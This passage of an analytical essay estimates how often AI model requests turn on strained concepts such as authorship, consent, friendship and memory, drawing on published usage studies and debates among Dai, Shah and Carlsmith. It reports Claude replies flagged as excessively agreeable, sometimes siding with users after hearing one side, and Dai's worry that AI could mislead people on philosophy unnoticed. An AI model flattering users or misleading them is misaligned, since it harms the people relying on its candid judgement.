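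In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), design their own studies with the tool. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. They could publish findings that Anthropic didn't like, but Anthropic ran the system and reviewed the results before handing them over. The samples included only consumer accounts, so they provide little evidence about workplaces that buy Claude for their staff.

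The pilot showed that results shift with the wording of a question. A poorly worded question can lead the model to miscategorize conversations, and the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that this had happened. If a question assumes that every conversation contains a problem, the model will also report one each time, however small. For example, a model asked "Which contested concept does this request involve?" might well name one for a request to convert a spreadsheet, so the question has to allow the answer "none".

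The outside teams couldn't keep revising their questions on private data, so they tested the questions on WildChat first. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations for each question. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the questions until the answers matched every time. However, they measured that final agreement on only ten conversations per question, the same ones they had used to improve the wording. After a further run on 10,000 conversations, they changed three rating scales from five points to six to stop the model from defaulting to the middle.

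Anthropic reports that some questions passed such a test on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. For estimating frequency, it recommends multiple-choice questions over open-ended groups. The groups change between runs, and each conversation goes into only one, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

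Researchers can check their labels for coding sessions against automatic records. When Anthropic did this, over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Researchers can't check labels for contested concepts this way, because no automatic record shows whether a request depended on a word such as "friend".

### A study that could be run

Researchers could start with 10,000 WildChat conversations, taking at most one from each apparent user and excluding templated prompts. They would pick one request at random from each conversation and keep the earlier messages for context. Each user would then count equally in the measured share of requests, so a few people who ask for many stories couldn't dominate it.

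A model would mark which contested concepts, if any, each request involves. People would then read a sample of about 1,000 requests. To find enough rare cases, the researchers could make flagged requests ten times as likely to be chosen, then count each of these a tenth as much in the final estimate. Dobi and colleagues use this kind of weighting at Pinterest. The sample must also include some unflagged requests so that readers can find what the model missed.

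Nine people would read each request. Some would deal with the concept in their work, such as teachers and editors for authorship, and others would be ordinary users, since specialists alone might see difficulties that don't trouble anyone else. They would answer questions about the facts, say whether the word applies, and name the feature that decided it. Half would get a differently worded question, to show how much the wording changes the result. The researchers would repeat a tenth of the requests later. Before starting, they would define a concept as contested if at least three of the nine readers reject the majority's view or can't decide.

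Another panel would judge the same requests with a person in place of the assistant, to separate strain from older disagreements. If people are just as divided over a personal statement that the applicant's cousin wrote, the assistant probably hasn't strained the concept.

Paired responses would test whether a request depends on a concept. For each request in contact with a concept, a writer would prepare two replies of similar length and quality, each suited to a different way of applying the concept. For the personal statement, one reply would ask the applicant about her first shift at the care home and the other would be a finished draft. New raters would then choose the better reply. Half would be told to assume that a statement is personal only if the applicant composed it, and half that her experiences are enough to make it personal. The request depends on the concept if the two groups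 prefer different replies, and is only in contact with it if they prefer the same one, as they probably would for the commas. Some pairs should differ only in phrasing, to show how often the groups differ by chance.

The researchers could then use a tool like Anthropic Insights to apply the same multiple-choice questions to a provider's data. To correct those results, they would need to know how often the classifier makes mistakes on that provider's conversations, which outsiders can't read. Volunteers could donate their chat histories for hand-checking, as the 80 ChatGPT users in the memory study did. But volunteers might well leave out personal conversations, such as one in which they asked an assistant to be their friend.

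## What usage data show about frequency

The large studies of how people use assistants sort conversations by topic, purpose or risk, and none counts the requests that depend on a strained concept. The nearest figures cover writing, companionship, personal advice, conflicts of value and tasks with serious consequences, which only partly overlap with those requests.

### Writing

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

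Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. It was still the most common use at work, making up about 40% of work messages. In roughly two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise change text they had supplied. In the other third, they asked for new text, such as a personal message or a story.

Writing new text and changing supplied text each include both difficult and uncontroversial requests. Correcting a comma and thoroughly rewriting a report both count as editing, but people disagree about who wrote the rewritten report. Summarizing a meeting transcript also counts as changing supplied text, but the difficulty there is whether the manager's colleagues agreed to the recording. Plenty of new text, such as an out-of-office reply, is uncontroversial.

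These shares may have changed since 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users and still ranks writing among the top three uses. Multimedia ranks below these, at 7.8% of messages. It includes making pictures, the subject of Thaler's and Allen's court cases, so counting only writing misses some requests that involve authorship.

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work also grew, from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the trend continued to December 2025. This probably makes strained concepts somewhat more common, because personal writing such as a eulogy has no equivalent of the employer who can decide whose name goes on a report.

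### Companionship

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. They contrast this with a 2025 estimate by Zao-Sanders that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI. He collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and they think this sample was unrepresentative. That seems right, since people are more likely to post about an assistant that helped them through a divorce than about one that converted a recipe to grams.

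Still, 1.9% is a poor estimate of how often people treat an assistant as a friend. The category includes a user who asks how to apologize to her brother, even if she thinks of ChatGPT as a reference book, while someone who only wants to chat may fall under "Greetings and Chitchat." When the researchers sorted the same messages by purpose, 11% neither asked for information nor gave ChatGPT a task. Some of those were presumably just thanks, but the share of messages in which users want nothing done is evidently well above 1.9%.

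The sample also leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing chats for training, and deleted conversations. Teenagers and people who delete their chats may well confide in an assistant more than others. The data also don't cover companion apps, which people use specifically for company.

A small share of messages can also involve many people. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If everyone sent the same mix, the 1.9% about relationships or personal reflection would come to about one message per person every two weeks. Some people probably send dozens in a bad week, while others never send any.

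### Personal advice and value tension

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 23 value tensions in 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. Their count is the only one of these figures that concerns a difficulty within the request rather than its topic, and it covers only requests for personal advice.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh started from a list of 19 values that psychologists use, including security, achievement and caring for others. The values fall into four broad groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence (roughly, concern for others). A model rated each value as absent from the request, somewhat relevant or central. They counted a tension whenever at least two central values came from different groups.

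Suppose a woman asks whether to take a better job abroad while her father is ill at home. The rule would count her request because achievement and caring are both central and come from different groups, even though no concept in it is strained. The rule could even count a request with no conflict. A student asking whether to volunteer overseas may care about adventure and helping people, and the trip offers both.

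The method would also miss most requests that contain a strained concept. The eulogy, the personal statement and "Just be my friend tonight" are not requests for advice, so they would drop out before the model checked for a tension. The 23 cases might include no strained concepts, while the other 9,977 messages might include many. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call their estimate conservative because value tensions also arise in other tasks and later in conversations. As a measure of strain, 0.23% is therefore a low estimate, but the true rate could be even lower. It is also an imprecise measure of value tension, because with only 23 cases, chance alone could put the real rate anywhere between about 0.15% and 0.35%.

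#### Why one count is six times the other

Advice makes up 0.9% of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's sample, but about 6% of the sample in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic took a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. Its classifier excluded requests for facts or general opinions and found 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, with questions like "Should I…?"

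At least some of the gap comes from whether a study counts whole conversations or only opening messages. A user may open by asking what a clause in her employment contract means and ask twenty minutes later whether she should resign. Anthropic's count would include that conversation, but a count of opening messages would not.

The two datasets also have different users. In WildChat, someone who pastes the same story prompt two hundred times adds two hundred messages that aren't about advice. Filtering for unique users removes that effect from Anthropic's figure. WildChat also dates from 2024 or earlier, and people may have become more willing to ask an assistant about their lives since then.

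The definitions may differ as well. Health and careers account for more than half of Anthropic's guidance conversations, and a personal-advice classifier might have excluded some of those. Researchers could separate these explanations by using Anthropic's question to classify WildChat twice, first by opening messages and then by whole conversations. If the share rose from 1% to 4%, the unit of analysis would explain most of the difference.

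If a quarter of Claude's guidance conversations contained a value tension, as in WildChat, the rate would be about 1.5% of conversations, more than six times the 0.23% figure. This estimate is rough because it applies a fraction from one group of users to another.

About 12% of the guidance conversations concerned relationships, or 0.7% of all the conversations Anthropic examined. Its classifier flagged Claude's replies as excessively agreeable in 25% of these, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In some, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic wants Claude to be like "a brilliant friend" who speaks frankly. A user who thinks a friend should take her side might not consider the same replies too agreeable, so the measurement depends a little on what "friend" means.

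### Consequential tasks and delegated judgement

A strained concept matters only if something practical depends on it, so it helps to know how often requests have real stakes. Of the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues could assess, 56% reached at least their "consequential" level, which Anthropic explains as work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The share was highest when users wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did consequential work themselves instead of giving it to AI.

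People use assistants for more than trivial things, which removes one reason for thinking that strained concepts hardly matter. It doesn't raise the estimate of how many there are, because a request can be consequential without straining any concept. If a formula in a payroll spreadsheet is wrong, forty people get the wrong wages, but nobody disputes what any of the words mean.

Shao and colleagues also found that the human led the work in 72% of conversations and that users usually adapted Claude's output before using it. That slightly lowers the estimate for authorship, because a user who reworks a draft has a better claim to be its author.

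At the other extreme, some users defer to the assistant on nearly everything. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with distorted beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. Of the three, distorted belief was the most common in its severe form, but it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

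In one pattern that bears on authorship and impersonation, users asked "what should I say" over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and received ready-to-send romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". They appeared to send many of these messages word for word. Some users who sent messages drafted by the assistant regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The messages were theirs by the criterion of responsibility, since they had approved the words and sent them under their own names, but they didn't recognize themselves in them.

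The rate of under one in a thousand covers only severe cases, so it can leave out a person who wonders whether a message is really hers but is at no risk of losing touch with her own values. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average, which makes such cases hard to find through complaints. Among conversations users submitted as feedback, these cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the people who send feedback may have changed over that year, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

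### From 0.23% to 24%

These figures allow a rough range, provided that each end keeps its definition:

| What counts as a case | Share | Requests needed for an even chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| A request for advice that contains a value tension | 0.23% of opening messages | About 300 |
| A request to write new text | About 8% of messages | 9 |
| Any writing request | About 24% of messages | 3 |

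The 8% is a third of 24%. It is approximate because the one-third comes from a whole year of messages, and writing's share was above 24% for most of that year.

The two larger figures measure how often the concept of authorship comes up, and the smallest measures a different problem. So the range isn't a confidence interval, and the true frequency could fall outside it. The figures don't show what fraction of writing requests depend on who counts as the author. Authorship alone would account for 2.4% of messages if one in ten did, but only 0.24% if one in a hundred did. The lower result would be close to the figure for value tension, but only by coincidence.

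The share of messages that touch on these concepts could also be higher than 24%. Chatterji and colleagues found that 10.2% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and many of these could touch on whether coursework is a student's own. Each message has only one category, so adding this share to the 24% gives about 34%. Memory is harder to count because it isn't one of the topics. When the friend asked for a recipe and her assistant mentioned her separation, her request would have counted as cooking. If a user leaves memory switched on, almost any request could draw on it, so the share of her messages that involve memory could approach 100%.

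### One case in 300 requests

A rate of 0.23% sounds negligible, but people use assistants often. If every request has the same chance of being a case, and one request doesn't affect the next, then the chance of meeting at least one is:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − rate)^number of requests

With a rate of 0.0023 and 300 requests, this is 1 − 0.9977^300, or almost exactly 50%. After 1,000 requests it is 90%.

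An average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 sent 26 messages a week, or 300 in under three months. But the 0.23% is a share of opening messages, and many later messages only continue a request, like "10 more" after a list of outings for teenagers. If a typical conversation contained five of the user's messages, making 300 separate requests would take 1,500 messages, or a little over a year.

The assumption that requests are independent is clearly false. If a thousand people make 300 requests each, a rate of 0.23% gives 690 cases. If those cases fall at random, about 500 of the thousand people have at least one. But 20 people who rely on an assistant for help with their love lives could easily produce all 690, at about 35 each, and the other 980 would have none. Requests for fiction in WildChat come close to this second pattern.

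Cases also cluster in time for each person. Anna's friend may ask nothing difficult for two years and then, in the month she leaves her husband, ask the assistant to keep a secret, draft a message to him and be her friend. The applicant writes her personal statement in one autumn. For a given average rate, both kinds of clustering reduce the share of people who ever meet a case, so 50% is better read as a maximum than as a forecast. Clustering also means that people who meet one case will probably meet several.

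A developer sees the total across all users, and estimating that total doesn't require assuming independence. If one in five of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages in 2025 opened a conversation, and the WildChat rate applied to those messages, ChatGPT would have received about 8 million such requests a week.

### Coding agents and the denominator

Each share also depends on what other usage is counted in the total. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to code editors and agents, which their data don't cover. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series to September 2026, also excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

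Writing's share of messages can rise even if people ask for no more of it. Suppose 24 of 100 messages are about writing and 12 are about technical problems. If seven of the technical messages move to a coding agent, writing makes up 24 of the remaining 93, or nearly 26%. (Writing's actual share fell over that year because other uses grew faster.) Shares also differ between products because they depend on what else people use each product for. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while an earlier study that Chatterji and colleagues cite put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations.

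Adding the agents back can make almost any share look tiny. If 80 of 1,000 chats ask for new text, adding 1,000 coding sessions that ask for none lowers the share from 8% to 4%. An agent may also call its model many times to carry out one instruction. If each coding session involves 50 calls and each chat involves one, the same 80 requests make up 0.16% of all calls.

Coding sessions may also involve strained concepts, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Allen and the Copyright Office are arguing over much the same division of labour. If code counts as written work, nearly all of those sessions involve authorship, which would raise the share rather than lower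 it. But few of the sessions would depend on who the author is. A programmer who needs a login page wants one that works, whoever counts as its author, unless she has to submit it as her own coursework.

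## Whether strained concepts are rare or pervasive

Strained concepts look pervasive if we count every request that strains a concept, and much rarer if we count only those where the strain has consequences. For example, a programmer who needs a login page and a student who has to build one for coursework could send an assistant the same sentence. In both cases the assistant writes the code and someone else hands it over, which strains the concept of authorship. The programmer will probably never need to know who the author is, but the student's mark depends on it.

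Rees (2025) takes about the broadest view available in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, arguing that AI "defies many of the most fundamental, most taken-for-granted concepts" of the modern period and breaks the distinction between humans and machines through which people have understood themselves. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean many requests are hard to answer. For example, a user who wants a recipe in grams needs the same reply whether or not that distinction survives.

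### The argument for "pervasive"

A more specific argument about requests has four premises:

1. Many ordinary requests are in contact with concepts such as author, consent, impersonation, friend and memory.
2. In a good share of these requests, the criteria for the concept come apart.
3. When the criteria come apart, the right response depends on how the assistant applies the concept.
4. No settled convention decides how to apply it.

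If all four are true, assistants constantly face requests that turn on a strained concept.

The premise about contact is plausible because writing alone made up about a quarter of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. The premise about criteria is plausible too. When a user sends a sentence that an assistant wrote, the assistant composed it but the user is responsible for it. An assistant that stores a note about a user keeps a record of a conversation, though it is unclear whether the assistant was there for it.

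The argument is weakest at the third step. When an assistant writes an out-of-office reply, it separates writing the words from being responsible for them, and nobody minds. The separation usually affects the right response only if somebody will rely on the word. Admissions staff rely on "personal", and a colleague who confides in a video double relies on the manager being there. The user can also be the one relying on the word, as when she stops trying to remember something because an assistant has "promised" to remind her.

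Whether a convention exists depends on the setting. The applicant's university may have published a rule that the assistant can tell her to read, but nobody has published a rule about messages an assistant sends to a cousin at midnight, or about what information it should keep about a user's husband.

Someone who accepts every premise may still conclude that few requests are affected. Suppose 30% of requests involve one of these concepts, and in 30% of those, some of the concept's usual criteria are met and others are not. Suppose also that the response depends on the concept in half of those cases, and that no convention settles how to apply it in half of the cases left. Then about 2% of requests are affected (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5). These four proportions are invented, but each could fairly be called "many" or "a good share". A person who made 20 requests a week would still meet such a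 case roughly every two weeks, which is fairly often.

### Clear cases and chosen examples

The simplest objection is that most requests are clear cases. Hardly anyone hesitates over a corrected comma, for example. Thinking harder about such requests could raise doubts, since a philosopher can invent a doubt about almost any word, as Waismann did with his gigantic cat, but a doubt that troubles nobody in practice isn't strain. So most requests don't depend on strained concepts, though a substantial minority might.

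A more damaging objection is that the examples come from people looking for trouble. The eulogy is an invented request in which several words are strained at once. Allen and Heppner are known because they went to court, and everyday requests, such as help with a birthday card, don't lead there. Many of the requests were real, but examples selected for their problems can't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

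There is some bias in the other direction too. A friend who never learns that Anna was asleep when "she" replied won't complain, so collections of disputes miss cases like this. But this only makes the true frequency harder to guess. Unless researchers sample requests before knowing which ones are difficult, the objection stands against any claim about frequency. But it doesn't show that the concepts work smoothly in the cases people have found.

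Users also tend to want a result and don't care whether the concept strictly applies. The best reply to this objection is that the result often includes what other people do next. The applicant wants a place on a nursing course, and a well-written page won't help her if the university disqualifies her for it. The same reply works for a recorded meeting or a chat that a lawyer may later read. It fails for the retirement poem, and for the user who wants an evening of kind conversation and knows she is talking to an AI. Such requests are probably more common than the applicant's, so the objection removes many cases from the count.

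### Secretaries, ghostwriters, diaries and pen friends

People coped with most of these questions before there were assistants:

| Precedent | What it already separated | How people coped | What an assistant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Composing a letter from signing it | The employer read the letter, or the secretary signed "p.p." on his behalf | It can reply as the user at any hour, with nothing to show that she hasn't read the message |
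| Ghostwriter | Composing a book from getting credit for it | A contract and a fee | No second person holds rights, refuses to write something or can say where a story came from |
| Diary | Keeping a record from having it in mind | The writer chose the entries and kept the book | A company keeps the record, and software adds entries and uses them in its answers |
| Pen friend | Friendship from meeting | Each could tell that the other chose to write | It always replies, and whether it can care about the user is in dispute |

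The far larger scale on which assistants work, which people often cite in response to these precedents, matters when it changes what a reader can assume. Scale alone isn't enough, because a million ghostwritten letters raise the same question as one. When few applicants could get somebody else to write their statements, admissions staff could assume that applicants had written their own, and they were only occasionally wrong. If most applicants can get one written in a minute, a statement is no longer good evidence of how any applicant writes, even one who wrote every word. Wedding guests don't have this problem, because they mainly want the speech to be good.

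A better answer is that three of the four precedents involved a second person, who could refuse, keep a secret or take the blame. That answer doesn't work for the diary, which involved only the writer. The difference there is that the record now has another keeper and can respond to the writer.

The precedents also count for less than they seem to, because an old question may still have no agreed answer. People disagreed about whether a politician deserves credit for a speechwriter's best line before AI assistants existed, and they still do. Assistants didn't create this problem, but an assistant asked for a speech still has to deal with a concept that informed people apply differently.

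### How quickly conventions form

The difficulty may be temporary, because institutions have sometimes responded quickly. Soon after first demonstrating its telephone assistant, Google promised that it would identify itself. California's law on undisclosed bots took effect a year after that demonstration, and scientific journals quickly rejected AI systems as authors.

Those conventions formed quickly partly because a company, a legislature or a journal could act alone. They also dealt with a fairly easy question, whether a machine was speaking or could sign for a paper. The cousin can know that a machine sent a message and still not know whether she has an invitation. The concept of death changed more slowly. Twelve years passed between the Harvard committee's report and the model statute, and lawyers and doctors were still arguing over the statute's wording in 2023.

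Products can also change faster than habits. When Anthropic changed what deleting a conversation does to Claude's memories, users who had learned what "delete" meant had to learn it again. The appeal to conventions works well for journal bylines and calls to restaurants, but it is much less convincing for memory, and for friendship, where nobody can announce a rule as a journal editor can.

### Rare cases and repeated defaults

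How often a case comes up and how much it matters are separate questions. Anna's friend may tell an assistant about her marriage only once, but a court could read that conversation when it decides who the children live with. A case that came up once in a million messages would still have occurred about 18,000 times a week on ChatGPT in mid-2025.

A wrong default can also do harm that is too small to notice in any single request. Suppose an assistant always offers the finished personal statement before the questions about the care home. Each applicant loses an hour of thinking about why she wants to be a nurse, which is a small loss. But across a year's applicants, that default could determine what a personal statement is, without anyone at a university having chosen this.

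The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, gives a reason to worry less about strained concepts in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He suggests that as it becomes less clear whether a concept covers a case, the question often matters less, because the features that make the case unusual also remove some of what people valued in ordinary cases. For example, someone who values life needn't care as much about a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, even if it turns out to count as alive.

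This seems right about friendship. A person who values being listened to and cared for gets less of what she values from an assistant that only listens, whatever she calls it. But it doesn't apply to words with official consequences. If an applicant's statement is only half her own, her whole university place still depends on whether it counts as "her own", so the stakes stay high even when the term fits badly.

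### The argument from philosophical difficulty

If some requests turn on strained concepts and a few of those matter a great deal, helping people well might require an assistant to be good at philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has defended a much larger claim of this sort for years. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, holds that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways in which that could happen with advanced AI:

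- People answer the important questions first and program the answers into the AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress before space colonization, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
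- AIs are corrigible, which roughly means that they accept correction and direction from their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right.

Dai thinks that something would probably go wrong on each route, given competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses. The debate that followed was about philosophical difficulty in general, not ordinary requests such as eulogies or meeting notes, and nobody in it estimated how often an assistant encounters a philosophical question.

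Rohin Shah, summarizing the post for a newsletter, was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He thought it might "just work" if its overseers cared about these questions, though he stressed that he was very unsure. Dai replied that users' values could become corrupted, whether or not anyone intended it. In a fast-moving world, an AI might have to consult its user about many things, and its questions could change her values.

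Shah answered that such a question would presumably corrupt the user if she thought of it herself, so the danger isn't specific to AI. Shah added that the AI could help people develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. Dai objected that the AI may not be able to give this kind of philosophical help. Philosophers can't test their ideas against the world the way engineers test designs, so people might not notice an AI misleading them.

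They also disagreed about whether AI would be worse at philosophy than at technology. Shah expected future systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and pointed out that there is a lot of philosophical writing to learn from. Dai said that nobody understands how humans came to be able to do philosophy, so it is risky to assume that AI will acquire the ability the same way. Shah called this a strong argument. He remained optimistic, but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and left it out of his summary. Dai told another commenter that there was a significant chance we would get lucky and philosophy would turn out to be easy enough for a pretty good future.

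Dai's worry about questions applies here too, because whether the daughter accepts sentences her father never said may depend on how the assistant asks her. She can't wait for a theory, because the programme goes to the printer on Thursday. But her brother can object, and the family can print a correction. Dai's argument is strongest for mistakes that nobody can undo, and most mistakes about a eulogy can be corrected. An assistant could therefore be good enough for nearly all ordinary requests and still fall far short of what Dai thinks the long-term future requires.

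### Carlsmith's exceptions and Dai's later views

Carlsmith comes closer to ordinary requests, because he treats philosophy partly as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. He adds in a footnote that there may be no true answer about whether some concepts still apply once our picture of the world has changed, and that this may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using them. He expects very capable AIs to understand how humans would extend a concept, and worries more about whether the AIs would be disposed to extend it the same way.

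He says that in many cases an AI that is unsure can ask. His main exception is manipulation, where asking may not work because the situation is too complicated for a human to understand, there is no time to ask, or the answer depends on how the question is worded. Only the last reason clearly applies to the daughter.

Some readers thought *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* made the problem sound too easy. One commenter asked what would happen if AIs overtook people in most fields but lagged behind in philosophy, since by then it might be too late to stop. The commenter saw one narrow way out, which was for the AIs to recognize that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters.

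Dai still treats the problem as urgent. He writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades. In a 2026 interview for Forethought, a research organization, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people have to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether AI systems' wisdom must lag behind their skill at coding and science, and whether well-designed institutions could make philosophical agreement unnecessary. This last possibility matters for ordinary requests too, because a university or a court can decide how a word applies without anyone resolving the philosophical question.

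### Defaults, questions and reasoning

Someone who doubts that assistants need philosophy could say that good defaults are enough. A developer thinks about the concept once and writes a rule, and the assistant follows it. The Forethought interview shows how well this can work. To protect Dai's privacy, the audio is an AI narration of an edited transcript of the conversation, as listeners are told on the episode page. They hear a voice that isn't Dai's reading words he spoke or approved, but after one sentence of explanation, hardly anyone needs to decide whether he is "speaking".

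Friendship is the hardest case for defaults. A rule that keeps an assistant cool and factual may help a user who stays up late so that the assistant won't feel lonely. The same rule would irritate someone who says "my best AI friend" as a joke and knows what she means. Both might type "Just be my friend tonight", so a rule that responds only to the wording can't suit both. Defaults are also limited by the concepts of the people who write them. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants want, as ants understand it. These humans help with bridges and defence but never investigate the world scientifically, because the ants had no concept of science and so couldn't ask for it.

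Another position is that the assistant only needs to ask the user. This respects her right to decide, and it works when the decision is hers alone, but the assistant must first notice that there is something to ask. A discussion of *Value generalisation 2* distinguishes noticing that a situation is unfamiliar from weighing the concepts to reach a verdict, and suggests that people don't do the noticing by reasoning in words. If that is right, an assistant could be excellent at discussing consent and still start recording without noticing that consent is in question.

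Asking the user also helps least with consent, because someone else has to agree. Even if the manager answers all the assistant's questions, the trainee still hasn't consented. Asking everyone in the meeting would be better, but the trainee may not feel able to refuse.

The most demanding position is that an assistant must reason about the concepts itself. Impersonation is the hardest case for this position, because an assistant on the telephone can say "I'm an AI system, calling for Anna", which solves most of the problem without any analysis of what impersonation is. Somebody had to think of that sentence, but a developer can do so once for every call. People would also need a way to check an assistant's reasoning. In another interview for Forethought, Moorhouse and the writer Matthew Adelstein discussed whether people could tell that an AI was better than humans at philosophy.

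An assistant needs a little of each approach to handle authorship. It can refer the applicant to her university's rules by default, and it can ask a question to identify the man who wouldn't eat alone. It may also need to do some reasoning if the rules require only that the statement be "her own".

Memory best supports the view that an assistant has to reason. When Anna's friend types "Forget what I told you about my ex", a default will probably delete too much or too little. The assistant has a note that she is careful with money, which it inferred from those late-night messages. Before it can ask her a useful question, it has to work out that the note might count as something she told it. That takes some thought about what forgetting is, but not a theory of memory. The assistant can then show her the note, say where it came from and ask whether to delete it too.
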